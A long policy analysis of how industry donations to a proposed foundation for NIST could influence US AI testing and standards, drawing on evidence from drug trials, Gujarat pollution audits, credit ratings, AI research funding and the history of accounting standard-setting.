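# Industry donations to foundations that support AI safety standard-setters, and the risk of capture

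## How private money reaches public agencies through foundations, and why AI standards work may come to depend on it

An agency-affiliated foundation is a nonprofit, usually chartered by Congress, that raises private money to support one US public agency's mission while remaining legally separate from it. The oldest, the National Park Foundation, traces its origins to 1935. Since the 1980s Congress has set up similar bodies for research agencies, including the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Bills in Congress would add one for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency for measurement science and standards. NIST houses the main US government body for testing artificial intelligence. The companies whose models it tests are among the most likely large donors to a NIST foundation, and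 their money might pay for better tests but might also, over some years, make the tests less strict.

### What a foundation can do that an agency cannot

Federal agencies do not always need a foundation to receive private money. The health secretary, for example, may accept gifts for the Public Health Service under a general statute, according to *A NIST Foundation to Support the Agency’s AI Mandate*, a 2024 memo from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a policy group. But many agencies that may accept philanthropic money may not solicit it, the National Academy of Public Administration (NAPA) found in a 2021 study of eleven foundations and similar bodies for the Department of Energy. Those agencies have to wait for donors to approach them, while a foundation can employ fundraisers.

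Congress writes into the founding statutes of the research foundations that each is "not an agency or instrumentality of the United States" (Gallo, Hogue and Sargent, 2022, *Agency-Related Nonprofit Research Foundations and Corporations*, a report by Congress's research service). Most foundations are therefore exempt from the laws that open an agency's records and meetings to the public and subject its spending to an inspector general. Supporters count this as a benefit. ITIF's *Mind the Gap* (2020), a think-tank proposal for an energy foundation, praises the Biomarkers Consortium, a drug-research partnership of 32 companies and several public bodies, because its members can meet without the burdens of the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which governs how agencies take advice from outside groups. Critics reply that these burdens let outsiders routinely check that a body with a public purpose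 still serves it. To keep the speed that the exemption allows, a foundation's designers would need to give outsiders another way to check.

The table lists the five foundations most relevant to the NIST proposal. For the first four, the dates and most of the sums come from Gallo and colleagues, the newer CDC total from FAS, and the agricultural ratio from ITIF. The energy foundation's dates come from the Department of Energy, and the sum for setting it up comes from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that campaigns for a NIST foundation.

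| Foundation | Congress acted | Money raised | Support from the federal budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation for the NIH (FNIH) | 1990; incorporated 1996 | More than $1.2 billion by 2020 | $1.25 million to $5 million a year under a 2022 law |
| CDC Foundation | 1992 | $2.2 billion from 1995 to 2024 | $1.25 million a year |
| Reagan-Udall Foundation, for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | 2007 | Nearly $21 million from 2009 to 2022, FDA money included | $1.25 million to $5 million a year under the same 2022 law |
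| Foundation for Food and Agriculture Research (FFAR) | 2014 | $1.25 for each tax dollar, as of 2020 | $385 million in two instalments |
| Foundation for Energy Security and Innovation (FESI) | 2022 | First board 2024, first chief executive 2025 | $1.5 million for 2023 to set it up |

These bodies work in different ways. FNIH and the CDC Foundation mainly raise money for projects that their agencies want, and pass part of it on. FNIH gave NIH $22.7 million in 2019. FFAR starts from public money and awards grants that outside funders must match. The Henry M. Jackson Foundation for military medicine (1983) and the nonprofit corporations at veterans' hospitals (1988) mostly administer federal research grants. Published totals mix these models, and some are wrong. *NIST Needs an Independent Foundation to Support its Role* (Langevin, 2024) credits FFAR with $124 million since it began, but Gallo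 and colleagues give that sum for 2020 alone, including matching funds.

### NIST, its AI testing centre and the force of a voluntary standard

NIST is a standard-setter, a body that writes technical specifications, tests or guidelines for judging products, whether or not they are legally binding. It is not a regulator, and it is small for the work it has. In June 2024 IFP counted about 3,400 employees and 2,700 guest researchers, and put NIST's share of federal research spending at half a percent. FAS estimated its budget at $1 billion to $1.3 billion a year. Langevin gives $1.157 billion, against a White House request of about $1.5 billion, with more than a quarter of the money earmarked. She labels the figure fiscal 2025 but wrote before that year began, so it is a better guide to the agency's scale than to any one year's budget. According to a 2023 National Academies report she cites,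 63 percent of NIST's research buildings fell short of the Commerce Department's standard for acceptable condition.

The AI testing centre is smaller still. It began as the AI Safety Institute, which NIST launched after a presidential order of October 2023, and Congress allowed it up to $10 million in fiscal 2024. In 2025 it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By October 2026 it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the name used in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Its staff test advanced models, often before release, under voluntary agreements with the developers. When Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed up in May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reported more than 40 completed evaluations. It also described the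 centre as industry's primary point of contact in government for such testing, so the centre both tests the companies' models and acts as their liaison.

The centre's standing within government is weak. In June 2026 a House committee advanced a bill to put the centre into law and authorise its funding (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). The director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months in office, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026). In October the administration planned to have three of the centre's senior officials report to two White House officials, the science adviser Michael Kratsios and the national cyber director Sean Cairncross. By November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) described the centre as a "tiny" division that had no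 permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. The reporting plan complicates the case for a foundation, because the foundation's board would deal with NIST while the people who run the AI tests answered to the White House. A company that wanted to influence them could go directly to the White House, where the foundation's rules would not apply.

None of this would matter much if nobody had to follow the standards. IFP argues that standards are voluntary, so getting a bad one approved doesn't force anyone to use it. It gives the example of the Soviet Union pressing the International Organization for Standardization to adopt its shipping container design in the 1960s. The committee published several designs side by side, and the Soviet version found no buyers and later disappeared.

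Container customers could see which design suited them, but buyers of AI systems seldom can. A voluntary AI standard can still gain force through contracts, legislation and the courts. The Defense Department requires contractors who handle certain sensitive information to follow NIST's security requirements for it, so a company that ignores them cannot take the work. Langevin points to Colorado and New York City as places that already mandate some management of AI risk. Colorado's act, as passed in 2024, offered a legal defence to companies that found and fixed a violation and otherwise complied with NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. In a negligence case, a judge or jury may treat compliance with a recognised standard as evidence of reasonable care and departure from it as evidence of carelessness, though neither is conclusive. A lenient AI standard could therefore be valuable to a developer,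 since complying with it might help the developer win contracts and defend itself in court.

### The supporters' case, and the figure of $67

IFP and FAS first raise the problem of salaries. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, found in 2023 that NIST faced stiff competition and falling applications for highly specialised posts. The leading AI companies pay many times a federal salary. IFP proposes fellowships that pay closer to industry rates, funded by a foundation and defined with NIST's help.

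A foundation could also provide money faster than Congress, which appropriates it yearly and has to guess what an agency will need more than a year ahead. As an example of how wrong such guesses can be, IFP cites a panel of forecasters who in June 2021 expected AI systems to score 50 percent on a set of competition mathematics problems by 2025. The systems reached that score in eleven months. A foundation could release emergency money for testing a new model as soon as it appeared. It could donate computing power, which advanced AI research uses heavily, and run large prize competitions without the agency head's personal approval, which federal law requires for any prize above $1 million.

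The complaints about pay and the budget calendar are sound, but a foundation can deliver the promised speed only if it already exists, as IFP acknowledges. Congress authorised FNIH in 1990, the foundation opened in 1996, and it took seven more years to settle on its present work. FESI was authorised in August 2022 and got its first chief executive in July 2025, according to the Department of Energy. Developers would release several generations of models in that time.

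The most quotable figure for supporters is that agency foundations bring in $67 for every federal dollar. IFP took it from a Department of Energy press release, *DOE Launches Foundation for Energy Security and Innovation* (2023), which attributes the ratio to twelve nonprofits created since 1959 but does not list them or give the period covered or the method used. Readers cannot tell whether the figure is the average of twelve separate ratios or the ratio of two combined totals, which can differ enormously.

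The size of the figure probably depends largely on the choice of denominator. IFP compares the money raised with appropriations for administration. NAPA reaches a similar result for FNIH, roughly $80 raised per appropriated dollar, and it too divides by the small yearly sum that covers running costs. The ratio is much lower where Congress pays for the programme itself, as with FFAR, at $1.25. The Reagan-Udall Foundation had raised or received nearly $21 million by 2022, at least $6 million of it in yearly transfers from the FDA, so even if all the rest was private, it brought in at most about $2.50 per federal dollar. The Jackson Foundation has received $7.6 billion in federal grants and contracts since fiscal 2008, and any average that left those out would greatly overstate how much private money it raises per federal dollar.

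The large totals also depended on unusual events. Nearly $600 million of the CDC Foundation's $2.2 billion came in during the Covid-19 emergency. FNIH's rapid growth owed much to a single $200 million grant from the Bill and Melinda Gates Foundation, about a sixth of all it had raised by 2020. A NIST foundation could not count on a similar emergency or grant. It could seek some philanthropic money, since FAS cites reports of about $1.5 billion in gifts to AI work by large philanthropies and individual donors, and a joint pledge of $200 million by ten philanthropies in November 2023. It is unclear how much of that would go to a federal standards agency.

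The $67 figure doesn't show who gave the money or on what conditions. It counts a dollar from a member of the public during an epidemic the same as a dollar from a company whose product is under test. The ratio also doesn't show whether Congress then cut the agency's own budget, a danger legislators had in mind when they declared that FFAR's funding must not offset appropriations for agricultural research. The more private money a foundation raises per public dollar, the more it depends on its donors. NAPA's interviews suggest that foundations with too little public seed money have to trim their services to fit the donations they can raise.

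### What counts as capture

An agency can depend on industry money without being captured by the industry. The economist George Stigler gave the idea of capture its modern form in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that, as a rule, an industry acquires regulation, which then works mainly for the industry's benefit. Government can give an industry things it could not get alone, such as subsidies, barriers against new competitors or help in keeping prices up, and the industry offers votes and money in return. Firms organise to win these benefits because each stands to gain a lot, while the public does not organise because each person loses only a little. The theory explains a great deal, but perhaps too much, because a reader who accepts it can take almost any rule that an industry likes as proof of it.

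The definition of capture that best fits a standard-setter is a lasting shift in a public body's decisions away from the public interest and toward an industry's, caused by that industry's action. A donor that presses for a decision and fails has therefore not captured the body, and neither has a company whose interest happens to coincide with the public's. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss require anyone alleging capture to first say what the public interest required, in terms that evidence could disprove. The accuser must then show that policy moved away from it and toward the industry's interest, and that the industry intended the shift and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused it.

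The stricter test protects industry's expert input, which standards work needs. Engineers from competing firms write most international technical standards, because they know the products. Suppose a developer's engineer shows NIST that a test of hacking ability marks correct answers as failures. Her company gains from the repair, but anyone can rerun the test and confirm the error, and this is ordinary expert input. Suppose instead that the company argues for a pass mark that its next model will just clear. That may be capture or a reasonable view of the risk, and telling them apart requires knowing what mark the evidence supported and what the company was trying to do.

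Carpenter and Moss's standard for finding that an agency has been captured requires proof of intent. Such proof is hard to find and usually comes years late, so people drafting a foundation's rules cannot wait for it. A firewall, a rule or structure that stops a funder from influencing a decision, is easier to justify because it is enough to show that the funder has an opportunity and a motive to influence the decision.

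### One gift in six stages

Suppose an AI developer gives $5 million to a NIST foundation for a test of how well models can break into computer networks. The developer might gain influence when the foundation solicits or accepts the gift, when the terms are agreed, when the project is chosen, when the work is done, or when the results are published.

Donors can influence an agency's work before they give anything. Foundation staff take a list of the agency's needs to potential donors, and the needs that nobody will fund drop off the list. A developer may gladly pay for a test of network intrusion, which helps to sell its security products, but show no interest in a test of whether its chatbot deceives customers. This breaks no rules, and there is nothing yet to disclose. IFP advises interested donors to tell Congress, NIST and the National Academies what kinds of programmes they would be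 excited to fund. The National Academies would also propose candidates for the foundation's board. The advice is sensible for fundraising, but it also invites donors to help set the agenda.

The CDC Foundation has to review possible conflicts of interest before it accepts a gift meant for the CDC. But in 2016 a working group advising the CDC's director observed that the foundation "benefits financially from the grants it accepts and manages on the CDC's behalf". The foundation therefore loses income whenever its reviewers refuse a gift, and the loss matters more when it has few other donors.

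The donor and the foundation then make a gift agreement, a contract that sets out what the money is for, when the donor pays, and what the donor may and may not do. If the gift is restricted, the foundation may spend it only on a purpose the donor has named, so the donor decides the subject of the work. Paying in instalments gives the donor a less visible form of influence, because a developer that has paid $1 million and owes $4 million can express displeasure by paying late. An NIH advisory group had this in mind in 2018 when it recommended that any company money for opioid research come in full and without preconditions.

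Choosing the project means deciding who will build the test and what it will measure. NIH policy bars donors from taking part in peer review, in which outside scientists judge the applications, and from influencing a grant decision in any other way. Such a rule works only if the foundation's staff are willing to enforce it against a donor they will have to ask for money again the next year. Congressional investigators criticized how FNIH handled its role as intermediary when the National Football League tried to influence the choice of researchers for a brain study. In AI testing, donors could exert influence through more technical choices, such as how many attempts a model gets, which tools it may use and what score should cause alarm. These can look like minor details, and the developer's engineers will often know more about them than anyone else involved.

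AI standards work needs staff, computing power and access to models. IFP would place foundation-paid fellows inside NIST under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which lets staff of nonprofits and universities serve temporarily in federal agencies. A fellow who hopes to join a developer afterwards has a reason to judge it leniently, even if nobody asks. A company that donates computing power can withdraw it if it dislikes the results. Developers can also gain influence without donating anything, by controlling access to their models. They already lend CAISI versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, under voluntary agreements.

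At the last stage, publication, a donor may ask to see the results early, dispute the method, or urge a delay until the next model is out. In 2018 House appropriators told FNIH and the CDC Foundation to report the source and amount of every gift, along with any restrictions on its use, and not to list the giver of a restricted gift as anonymous. Such a list shows readers who gave money, but not whether a finding went unpublished. When a testing body stops publishing altogether, as CAISSI had by November 2026, outsiders lose the record they would need to show that its judgements had changed, which is the first step in proving capture by Carpenter and Moss's standard.

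## What research shows about funders' effect on findings

Direct measurements of how donations affect AI standards are lacking. The closest evidence comes from fields where companies pay for judgements about their own products, and it is strongest for drug trials and pollution audits.

### Drug trials

Reports of clinical trials usually name the funder, so researchers can compare results by funding source. In *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a review for the medical evidence network Cochrane, Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues (2017) pooled 75 papers that each compared company-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with studies funded in other ways. Together the papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

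Lundh and colleagues found that company-sponsored studies reported favourable results on whether the product worked 1.27 times as often as other studies (95 percent confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). If 50 of every 100 other studies favoured a product, that ratio would mean 63 or 64 of every 100 sponsored ones did. For favourable overall conclusions, the ratio was 1.34 (1.19 to 1.51). They graded the evidence on results as moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low. On harms, they had only four papers and an interval of 0.64 to 2.93, which is too wide to show whether sponsorship made a difference.

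Poor methods did not explain the gap. Reviewers of medical evidence score each study's "risk of bias" by checking, for example, whether it randomised patients properly, kept them and their doctors from knowing who got which treatment (blinding), and reported all its outcomes. Sponsored studies did no worse on these checks, and did better on blinding. But their conclusions matched their own results 0.83 times as often as those of other studies, based on six papers.

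Many of the choices that favour a sponsor come before the steps that these scores cover. A company can avoid testing its drug against the strongest rival by comparing it with a placebo, another of its own drugs or a different dose of the same drug. Most industry-funded trials used one of these comparisons, according to a 2006 overview that *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* cites. Such a trial may be run flawlessly without showing how the drug compares with that rival. In 2018, NIH cancelled a trial of moderate drinking that alcohol companies had largely paid for, partly over fears that its design would miss harms such as cancer.

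Agency-affiliated foundations often mix company money with other funds, and clinical trials with mixed funding favour the sponsor less often than those funded by industry alone. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* (Siena et al., 2023) found that results favoured the sponsor in 279 of 303 trials funded by industry alone (92 percent) and 85 of 106 with mixed funding (80 percent). Both figures are high partly because successful trials attract citations. Companies may also seek partners for the trials they are less sure of, so the difference doesn't show that adding public money makes a trial more neutral.

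### Which questions get asked

Sponsors can influence what the public learns by choosing which research questions to fund, even if they don't alter any results. In 2018 Alice Fabbri and colleagues at the University of Sydney reviewed 36 articles on this effect. Nineteen compared research topics by sponsor and showed that industry favours research on products and activities it can sell, as Research Career's *Research risked by corporate distortion* reported. Food companies, for example, tend to fund research on single nutrients, which they can add to a product and advertise, more than research on whole diets. Seven articles used companies' internal documents to describe how firms had steered entire fields toward topics that supported their legal and policy positions. The other ten relied on surveys and interviews with researchers.

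*The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* describes a separate study by Fabbri of projects sponsored by food companies. Of those projects, 40 percent looked at lack of exercise as a cause of poor health, and 10 percent looked at highly processed food. Exercise does affect health, and the individual studies may all be sound, but a reader of the whole literature would still overestimate how much inactivity matters compared with food.

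Some researchers dispute that industry money skews academic agendas much, and *Whose shoulders is health research standing on?* cites several analyses that found no significant shift. It also points out that both sides rely on surveys and interviews, and that researchers may not notice outside influences on their own choice of topic. The internal documents don't have that weakness, but they come from companies whose files became public, and those may be the worst offenders. The evidence is good enough to show that sponsors pay for different questions, but it is much weaker on whether their money changes researchers' minds or just goes to researchers who already agree.

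### The Gujarat auditing experiment

Sponsored and independent studies may differ in ways that nobody recorded, so an experiment that randomly assigns payment terms is stronger evidence than a large number of comparisons. Economists ran such an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 a court order had required heavily polluting plants there to submit a yearly audit of their emissions to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants reported paying about $480 on average, while proper measurement at a typical textile plant cost about $800, so some auditors were probably not taking all the readings.

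*Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment on all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. The researchers randomly assigned about half of the plants to new rules. They chose each of these plants' auditors by lottery and paid every auditor a flat fee of about $900 from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to recheck a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year the researchers also tied pay to accuracy, paying about $1,050 per audit to the half of auditors whose readings best matched the rechecks and about $700 to the least accurate quarter. The remaining plants kept the old system, and the colleges rechecked a sample of them near the end of the experiment.

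Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29 percent of readings as within the legal limit. Many of these false reports were just under the limit, where they would attract less attention than very low readings. For airborne particles, auditors reported 73 percent of plants at between 75 and 100 percent of the limit. In the rechecks, 19 percent of plants were in that range and 59 percent were over the limit.

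The new rules cut false passes by 23 percentage points, or about 80 percent. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at the same time reported higher pollution at the plants under the new rules, so the drop cannot be due only to honest firms replacing dishonest ones. Some cheating continued. For airborne particles, auditors under the new rules still put 39 percent of plants just below the limit, while rechecks found 14 percent in that range.

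Plants under the new rules also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower than those of the comparison plants. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, from J-PAL, the research network the economists belong to, puts the fall at 28 percent. Most of the fall was in water pollution. It came from the dirtiest plants, which the regulator was most likely to punish by cutting off their electricity, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. A few extreme readings among the comparison plants raise the estimate, which drops to 0.11 if the top 1 percent of readings are capped, although Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think those readings were genuine. For AI testing, the important point is that better information changed behaviour where a regulator was ready to act on it, and NIST has no comparable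 power over developers.

The experiment can't show which of the changes caused the effect, because every plant under the new rules got all of them and the sample was too small to test them separately. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another, since an auditor who earns more but faces no rechecks can keep the extra money without reporting more accurately, and an auditor who still needs the plant's business benefits from a reputation for leniency even when facing rechecks. There are hints about the effects of single changes, though from comparisons that weren't randomised. Reported pollution jumped when pay for accuracy began, and auditors in the comparison group reported more accurately after a recheck.

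The researchers raised the money in the central pool, and the plants paid no fees into it. So the experiment did not test an industry-funded pool, where companies might together press for lower fees or lighter checks. Gujarat moved closer to such a pool in 2015, when software began to assign auditors at random and plants began to pay a fixed price. But 3ie, which helped fund the experiment, reports in *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) that as of 2019 the regulator had not started the on-site rechecks its leaders approved in 2012. J-PAL's account of the reform omits this. The 80 percent figure therefore applies to the experiment's full package, and Gujarat's later system lacked a part that may have been essential. The same caution applies to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), which proposes a federal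 body that would assign AI auditors and collect fees from developers who opt in.

### Credit ratings

The bond market has long had the same arrangement as Gujarat's plants. The company or bank that issues a bond pays an agency to rate it, and can hire a different one next time. Regulators in many countries rely on these ratings, so an inflated rating can affect people who never bought the bond. Contracts and courts may rely on voluntary standards in a similar way.

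Duflo and colleagues summarise two studies from 2011 which suggest that the fees inflated ratings. Griffin and Tang studied one agency's ratings of collateralised debt obligations, which are securities backed by bundles of loans or bonds. The agency's internal surveillance team judged these securities more accurately than the business-oriented team that rated them, and the gap between the teams predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia compared the ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. Different methods might explain why the agencies disagreed, but would not readily explain why the disagreement grew with the business at stake.

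Neither study used random assignment or gives a single figure for the inflation, so this evidence is weaker than the evidence from Gujarat. One attempted remedy was a 2008 agreement between New York's attorney general and the rating agencies that required payment upfront. An issuer that disliked its rating could no longer hold back the fee, but it could still take its next bond elsewhere. A foundation that insists on receiving gifts in full has the same problem, because a displeased donor can still decline to give again.

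### Industry ties in AI research and evaluation

The AI studies count industry ties and compare topics, but they provide much less evidence on whether the findings are right. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch, Ruas and colleagues, 2025) traced the funding acknowledged in about 49,800 papers at ten leading AI conferences. The share of papers with industry funding rose from 4 percent in 2016 to 11 percent in 2020, then fell to 9 percent in 2022. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025) counted conflicts of interest rather than acknowledged grants, and found them in one in three peer-reviewed papers on language processing.

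Other researchers cite industry-funded papers often, with a median of 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with public or nonprofit funding and 10 for papers with no funding. Gnewuch and colleagues also make an unsound comparison of high-impact papers, reporting that they make up 12 percent of industry-funded papers and 4 percent and 2 percent of the other groups. These percentages match each group's h-index (the largest number h such that h papers have at least h citations each) divided by its number of papers. This method favors small groups and sets a different threshold for each one, such as 570 citations for industry-funded papers and 893 for publicly funded ones. The evidence that industry-funded research is inward-looking is also weak. Industry-funded papers cited one another about 2 percent more than the average paper cited them, and the other two groups were more inward-looking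 by the same measure.

In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) present stronger evidence from a neighbouring field, where the main companies, Meta, Google and Microsoft, are also AI developers. They took 295 papers on social media from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals, and searched public records for authors whom a platform company had recently funded or employed, or whose co-authors worked for one. Half the papers had such a tie, but only a fifth gave any sign of it. Of the 227 papers whose authors declared no competing interests, 42 percent had one within the journals' own time limits. A third of the academic editors also had ties. When the researchers checked editors' CVs against the public records, the records showed only 14 percent of the years in which a company had funded them, so the true numbers are probably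 higher. A foundation that relied on its advisers' own declarations would miss many conflicts.

The topics followed the same pattern as in the food studies. Papers with industry ties were unusually common in research on why people share false news and scarce in research on platform dynamics. Bak-Coleman and colleagues acknowledge that the companies may have changed what these scientists studied or backed scientists who already blamed users more than products. They also count a past collaboration as a tie, which is a weaker link than a salary.

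*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), a position paper that criticizes calls to wait for more evidence before regulating AI, reports that five of the seventeen signatories of a 2024 article on the subject had industry affiliations that the article did not disclose. One of the five was Meta's vice president for AI research.

Developers can also influence a test without paying for it. According to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), Meta privately tried 27 variants on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard on which users vote between chatbots' answers, before releasing its Llama 4 models. If the variants had been equally good and their scores had differed only by chance, the highest score would have been, on average, about two standard deviations above the variants' true level, even if every vote was honest. The paper simulates this kind of inflation, assuming that scores appear without delay,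 which makes the effect as large as possible. Its researchers have also outlined, but not run, a simulation of benchmark sponsorship, which would be relevant to disputes like the one over OpenAI's funding of the FrontierMath benchmark.

### Whether sponsors just choose better work

A sensible drug company uses what it knows about its products to drop weak ones before paying for large trials, so its trials would succeed more often than a university's even if nobody slanted the results. The same may be true of AI, where a developer's engineers often know which problems are worth studying. Industry-funded papers may also earn some of their citations by supplying widely used tools, such as PyTorch, a machine-learning library created by Meta. Bosten and Kleinberg do not treat a conflict of interest as a problem in itself, and they cite work in which industry funding was associated with more research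 output up to a point, after which the benefit vanished.

The Cochrane figures can't rule this argument out, because sponsored and independent trials often study different drugs. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) avoids this problem by comparing psychiatric trials that tested the same pairs of drugs but had different sponsors. A drug looked substantially more effective when its manufacturer had funded the trial. According to ScienceBlog, the antidepressant Effexor beat Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials funded solely by its maker, Wyeth, but in only one of three trials with other funding. Three trials are too few to prove anything about Effexor, and the evidence for a general effect comes from the full set of drugs.

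Because the trials compared the same two drugs, a better choice of drug can't explain the gap between their results. Differences in dose, trial length and the severity of patients' symptoms didn't explain much of it either. Part of the gap arose because some unfavourable trials were never published. That also helps to explain why the risk-of-bias scores didn't reveal the problem, since nobody can score an unpublished trial. Oostrom suggests that pre-registration, which means recording a trial publicly before it starts, may help. An AI testing body could similarly list every planned evaluation in advance and later account for each one, including those it abandoned.

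The argument is stronger in fields where the measured effect is small. *A Meta-Epidemiological Study of Positive Results in Clinical Nutrition Research* found that industry-funded studies reported only 3.2 percent more positive findings than others, and that research on grains accounted for most of the difference. Choosing topics well is also a skill. But a company judges a topic by its value to the company, and the studies of research agendas suggest that this often differs from its value to the public.

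### From findings to standards

People who write standards mostly interpret other people's evidence rather than run trials, so the closest parallel in medicine is the review article. *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias* compared reviews of artificially sweetened drinks and body weight. Three of the four industry-sponsored reviews reached favourable results, against one of the 23 others. Sponsored reviews were therefore about 17 times as likely to be favourable, but the confidence interval runs from 2 to 127, so the size of the ratio means little. Its direction agrees with the drug trials. Most reviews in both groups had a high risk of bias, so a quality score would not have identified the sponsored ones.

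The effect on research agendas applies most directly to AI standards, because a restricted gift works the same way whether it pays for a clinical trial or a chatbot test. The ratio of 1.27 can't be applied to them, because it describes companies that run or fund studies of their own products, whereas a donor to a NIST foundation would be at least two steps away from the people writing a test. Companies with rival interests also take part in standards work and have reason to expose each other's self-serving arguments, but this gives the public little protection where all the developers want the same thing, such as a lenient pass mark. There is hardly any evidence on how evaluators themselves respond to such pressures, and *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) lists the effect of conflicts of interest on AI evaluators' judgements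 among the subjects that still need research.

Gujarat's remedy depended on a second team being able to return to the same chimney and measure again. A testing centre can recheck a model's score in the same way if it keeps access to the same version of the model and a record of how it ran the test. It can't recheck a pass mark this way, because how much risk the public should accept is a judgement, not a measurement. For pass marks, a foundation's designers have to rely on rules about who may take part in the decision.

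## How accounting standard-setters moved from donations to a compulsory fee

Accounting standards, like pass marks for AI tests, are matters of judgement, such as whether a company should count the stock options it gives its managers as a cost. In the United States, the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), a private body, makes these decisions, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal securities regulator, expects public companies to follow them. For about thirty years, FASB was funded partly by donations from the companies and accounting firms that had to apply its rules. In 2002 Congress replaced the donations with a compulsory fee, which companies cannot withhold in protest. FASB is therefore the closest precedent for a foundation that funds a standard-setter, and its record can be compared before and after the change.

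### The foundation and its donors

The Financial Accounting Foundation oversees FASB, appoints its members and raises its money, but the board sets the standards. Board members have to give up their previous jobs. Most of what is known about how FASB was funded before the compulsory fee comes from hearings that Congress held after Enron collapsed, published as the Senate Banking Committee's *Accounting Reform and Investor Protection* (2003). Paul Volcker, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, told the senators that FASB earned more than half its revenue by selling its standards and got the rest from industry contributions. David Ruder, a former SEC chairman who had spent five years on the foundation's board, said the contributors were accounting firms and businesses. Neither man said how much each group gave, but Ruder called the accounting profession supportive and business generally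 unsupportive.

Ruder also testified that businesses sometimes withdrew their money, or never gave any, because they disliked FASB's standards or the way it wrote them. He named no company or standard. He had a reason to stress the problem, because he wanted Congress to arrange steadier funding, but he was well placed to know who had stopped paying.

The investors and investment banks that relied on company accounts gave little, since they could read the accounts whether or not they paid. Donations therefore came mostly from people the rules constrained. A NIST foundation would probably face the same imbalance, because the customers and members of the public who would benefit from strict AI tests have less reason to donate than developers do.

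### The retreat over stock options

A stock option lets an employee buy shares later at a price fixed today. If the share price rises, the employee gains at the expense of the other shareholders, whose stakes shrink. In the 1990s companies could deduct this cost from their taxable income and still leave it out of the earnings they reported to investors. In 1993 FASB proposed that they count it as an expense.

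Both groups of donors, companies and audit firms, fought the board "tooth and nail", according to a summary that Senator Carl Levin put into the Congressional Record's *Statements on Introduced Bills and Joint Resolutions* (2002). In 1994 the Senate voted 88 to 9 for a non-binding resolution against the plan. Arthur Levitt, then the SEC's chairman, also urged the board to give way, which he later called his biggest mistake in the job. In 1995 FASB settled for a rule that let companies disclose the cost in a footnote.

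By early 2002 only two members of the S&P 500, Boeing and the grocery chain Winn-Dixie, voluntarily subtracted the cost of stock options from their earnings. An analyst at the bank Bear Stearns estimated that if every company in the index had done so, the index's earnings for 2000 would have been 9 percent lower.

The episode largely meets Carpenter and Moss's test for capture, since the industry's intent was plain and the board gave up a rule it had thought right. But the evidence suggests that the industry prevailed through political pressure. Sir David Tweedie, who chaired the International Accounting Standards Board (IASB), told the senators that Congress had forced the outcome. Nobody at the February hearings attributed it to a withdrawn donation, though the board must have known that its donors opposed the rule.

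### Enron's question

The IASB began work in London in April 2001, with a foundation modelled on FASB's. Volcker chaired the foundation's trustees, who started by asking roughly 300 of the world's largest companies, including Enron, for money.

On 23 February 2001 David Duncan, a partner at Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, e-mailed four colleagues that Volcker had asked Enron's chairman, Kenneth Lay, for $100,000 a year for five years. Enron's chief accounting officer, Richard Causey, wanted to know whether this would bring "any formal or informal access" to the rule-making process, such as meetings with the trustees. Duncan thought Causey was inclined to pay because Enron wanted to increase its "influence in rulemaking broadly".

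The Los Angeles Times' *Enron Plan Sought to Shift Blame* reported the exchange as an attempt to gain influence in return for a $500,000 pledge. The e-mail supports a narrower account, since the trustees asked for money first, as they asked many companies, and Causey's question is known only from his auditor's account of it. Levin published the e-mail without any reply from Duncan's colleagues, so it is unclear whether anyone at Andersen encouraged Causey to expect access.

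Enron had a stake in the rules. It had saved an estimated $597 million in federal tax from 1996 to 2000 by deducting the cost of stock options, while leaving that cost out of its reported earnings. The IASB soon took up the subject. Duncan also mentioned that he had recently asked Enron, at a colleague's request, to give money to FASB's trust. Andersen was thus asking a company it audited to help fund the board whose rules Andersen was supposed to enforce on that company. A foundation that lets its donors recruit other donors can end up with similar conflicts, and its staff may never learn of them.

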